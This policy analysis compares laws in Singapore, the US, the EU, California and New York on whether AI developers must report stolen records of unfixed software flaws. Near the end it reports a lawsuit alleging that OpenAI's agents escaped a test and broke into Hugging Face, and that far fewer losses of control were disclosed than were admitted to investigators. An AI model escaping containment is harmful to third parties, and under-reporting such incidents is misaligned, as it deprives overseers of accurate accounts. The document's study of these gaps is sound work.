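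A designation lasts five years, and the government would keep the list secret to avoid identifying targets for attackers. A designated organisation must describe the security of its systems on request, follow the Commissioner's codes and directions, and accept an approved auditor if told to. It must also report certain breaches of the confidentiality of its data, even if they don't interrupt its service. The maximum fine for failing to report is S$200,000 or 10% of the organisation's yearly turnover in Singapore, whichever is greater. The duties are lighter than those for critical infrastructure because the government expected attacks on these organisations to do less damage.

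None of this is in force. Singapore brought other parts of the amendment into effect on October 31, 2025, but left this part out, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A legal guide by Lim, Alfred and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still lists it as due "at a later date".

#### Whether an AI developer would qualify

Anthropic's list of unfixed software flaws would probably count as sensitive information. Singapore's banks and hospitals use much of the same open-source software as those elsewhere, so some of the several thousand flaws are likely to be serious for them. The Commissioner would have to be satisfied that disclosure "will" cause significant harm, which would be hard to establish for any single flaw but is a reasonable conclusion about the whole list. Keeping the list on a rented cloud server would not help Anthropic avoid designation, because the law treats a virtual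 computer as under the control of whoever manages its security.

The law applies only to an entity "incorporated or established under any written law", which in Singapore's statutes means Singapore's own law, so it does not cover Anthropic and OpenAI, which are American companies. The Commissioner could designate a local subsidiary, but only if the subsidiary itself controlled the computers that held the secrets, and a sales office probably would not.

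Parliament could have written this differently, because the same amendment created a category for major cloud and data-centre providers, also not yet in force, that can include companies serving Singapore from abroad (Singapore Statutes Online, *Cybersecurity Act 2018*, 2018). But those providers would have to report incidents that disrupt their service or seriously affect their business in Singapore, and a quiet theft of information about flaws might do neither. An American developer could therefore be covered by the rules on service disruptions but not by the rules for companies that hold sensitive information.

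Singapore licenses companies that test customers' defences by trying to break in. One reason, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Act*, is that these companies have access to clients' sensitive information. A developer whose model searches a client's code has such access too. A developer that sold these searches might need a licence, but the act covers only services provided "for reward", so it would not cover Anthropic's free scanning of open-source projects.

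The Commissioner can also question anyone about a cyber incident and demand their records, and in serious cases can order repairs. These powers are in force now, but they help only after the Commissioner has heard about the incident, and an AI developer has no general duty under the act to report one.

### Facility clearances for classified work

An American company needs a facility clearance before it can receive classified information. A government agency or a cleared company must sponsor it for a contract that requires the access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the system for the Pentagon and many other departments, then investigates the company and its senior managers. Anthropic held a top-secret clearance when the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

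DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control and influence. A company must disclose any foreign investor with 5% or more of its voting shares, and whether it earns 30% or more of its revenue abroad. Disclosure does not disqualify a company. If a foreign investor has little influence, the board may only have to pass a resolution that keeps the investor away from classified work. If foreigners control the company, it may have to hand that control to American citizens the government has approved. These questions matter for AI developers, which sell to customers worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both raised money from Gulf state investment funds.

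Inspectors from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) check how the company stores classified documents, who can open them, whether the government has approved the computers that hold them, and how the company watches for disloyal employees. They also interview staff, then rate the company on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. The company must promptly report any loss or suspected compromise of classified information. DCSA can suspend or revoke the company's clearance, which would end its classified work.

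The rules for classified information are the strictest that apply to what AI developers learn from working with partners, but they cover very little of it. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. That can include a flaw in a weapons system, but not a flaw that Anthropic finds in publicly available software on its own initiative, even if the NSA has found the same flaw and classified its own report. Inspectors who check how companies protect classified information would have no reason to look at the office systems where staff discuss such flaws.

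### Unclassified military information

The Pentagon also shares a great deal of sensitive but unclassified information with contractors, such as technical drawings and details of military equipment. Its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), require them to protect this information with 110 security measures, including two-factor login and records of who did what on a system. Contractors that discover a cyber incident affecting the information must report it within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected computers for at least 90 days. They must impose the same duties on any subcontractor that handles the information.

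For years defence contractors mostly graded their own security. In March 2025 one of them, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle US Justice Department claims that it had misreported its security. The company had given itself 104 points out of 110, but an outside assessor later gave it minus 142.

The Pentagon responded to this kind of grading with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. At the lowest, companies still assess themselves. At the middle level, which uses the 110 measures, many need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years. At the highest, the government does the assessment. The Pentagon began putting these requirements into contracts in November 2025, and under its original timetable outside certificates would become common a year later.

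These rules could protect some of what soldiers type into GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon has approved for sensitive unclassified material. They could also cover information about flaws that a developer finds in military software under a contract. But they don't apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf products or to commercial information unrelated to a Pentagon contract. If Northgate, the hypothetical maker of medication software, sells only to civilian hospitals, DFARS doesn't protect information about flaws in its software, even when that information is stored on the same server as the Pentagon's.

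### Laws written for AI models

Europe, California and New York have imposed security duties tied to AI models themselves. The rules in all three places would cover the large frontier developers even if no one had shown that a bank or hospital depends on them.

#### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of €36.5 billion could be fined about €1.1 billion, roughly six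 times the maximum total of DORA's daily fines for the same company.

A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, fills in the details. Signatories aim to stop criminals and insiders from stealing unreleased weights, a goal close to level 3 on RAND's scale. They must report within five days if a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of its weights, and within two days if it leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

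These duties mostly don't cover partners' information. They apply to models and the infrastructure models run on, which excludes a disclosure team's list of unfixed flaws. An explanatory passage in the act mentions securing data sets as one way to protect a model, so a partner's files might be protected if the developer used them for training.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework for their frontier models. The framework must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

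Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that includes damage to property. So if thieves used stolen weights to empty bank accounts, an employee who warned the authorities might have legal protection even though the company had no duty to report the theft.

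Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53's framework and reporting duties. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group could not take the dispute to court itself, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

#### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought its definitions close to California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

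The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by including thefts of model weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Even that version would not have covered partners' secrets.

### A theft of 500 flaws

Suppose thieves break into a large American AI developer and copy its reports on 500 unfixed flaws in software from 40 makers. Thirty are open-source projects, and nine are companies, including Northgate, that pay the developer to search their code. The last is a defence contractor that hired the developer to examine an unclassified logistics program for the Pentagon, and 20 of the flaws are in that program. The thieves do not touch the model weights. When the developer discovers the theft, no service has stopped and nobody has been hurt.

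| Rule | Who must hear of it | How soon | Who could punish the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's special-interest rules, if they were in force and covered the developer | Commissioner of Cybersecurity | A period that regulations would set | Singapore's courts, with a fine for not reporting |
| Facility clearance | Nobody, because no flaw is classified | Promptly, if one were | DCSA, if classified information were involved |
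| DFARS and CMMC | The Pentagon and the defence contractor, about 20 flaws | 72 hours for the Pentagon; as soon as practicable for the contractor | The Pentagon, by ending the work; the Justice Department, if the developer lied about its security |
| EU AI Act | Probably nobody | Five days under the code, if the developer's model was involved in the breach | European Commission, if the developer broke its duties on the model |
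| SB 53 | Probably nobody | 15 days, if the incident qualified | California's Attorney General, if the developer broke its framework or misled the public about it |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably nobody | 72 hours, if the incident qualified | New York's Attorney General, on similar grounds |

Only one of the 40 makers would have a right to be told about the theft, because it is a military contractor. The other 39 could keep treating 480 flaws as secret while someone exploited them. Neither CIRCIA nor DORA would guarantee Northgate a warning. CIRCIA would require a report to CISA once its rule takes effect, and DORA would apply only if the developer were a designated supplier to European banks.

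The result might not change even if the theft later led to deaths. Suppose a criminal gang used Northgate's flaws to shut down hospital systems and 60 patients died. SB 53 covers harm on that scale when a frontier model helps create a weapon such as a biological one, carries out an attack without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. People working from a stolen list would meet none of these conditions. The developer might have to report the attack if its own model had carried it out by itself.

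Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software in the EU to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This duty falls on Northgate, which may not know that anyone has stolen details of the flaw, and it applies only after attacks have begun.

#### Punishment under older laws

A state can also use general consumer law against an AI developer. On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that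 it admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said California's suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, and such an order could do more than any fine in SB 53.

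The same approach might work after a theft of partners' secrets if the developer had broken a promise to guard them, but it would be less useful if the developer had made no such promise. A lawsuit months later would also come too late for the 39 makers, who need to know which flaws to repair first.

### What contracts could add

A contract could close most of this gap for the nine paying companies. Northgate could require the developer to report a suspected theft within 24 hours and identify the stolen entries. It could also limit how long the developer keeps the details of each flaw, and require it to pass the same duties on to any outside firm that reviews the findings. DFARS already requires military contractors to pass similar duties on to their subcontractors.

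Northgate might struggle to get these terms because it is a small customer of a very large company. A bank or a defence ministry could insist on them, and the developer might then find it simpler to offer them to everyone. Compensation is harder to get because software suppliers commonly limit what they owe to about a year's fees. If Northgate pays $200,000 a year, that is $667 for each of its 300 hospitals, which would not pay for one technician to do a day or two of emergency work. The hospitals probably could not claim even that, because they have no contract with the developer.

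The 30 open-source projects are the larger problem, because most never asked anyone to search their code and have signed no agreement. Projects that join a scheme such as Anthropic's OSS Scanner agree to receive reports, so a developer could promise them a warning when they sign up. For the rest, the developer could put the promise in its public disclosure policy. Keeping the promise would take little work, since the developer already has an address for every maintainer to whom it has reported a flaw.

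A developer that has just had details of 500 unfixed software flaws stolen has strong reasons to stay quiet, and maintainers who never learn of the theft can't complain that nobody warned them. A voluntary promise to warn them is therefore least reliable when many flaws have been stolen, which is when they most need the warning. A short law could require anyone who holds details of many unfixed flaws in other people's software to tell the makers within a day of discovering a probable theft. It should cover security firms and government clearinghouses as well as AI developers, because a stolen flaw is equally dangerous whoever held it.

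The objections to such a law are good reasons to delay a public announcement, but weaker reasons to keep the makers uninformed. Forty private warnings could leak, and a thief who heard of them might rush to use the flaws before anyone repaired them. Police may also want time to watch an intruder who doesn't know that anyone has noticed. But F5, which delayed its public announcement for 67 days, could spend that time writing repairs only because it knew what the intruder had taken.
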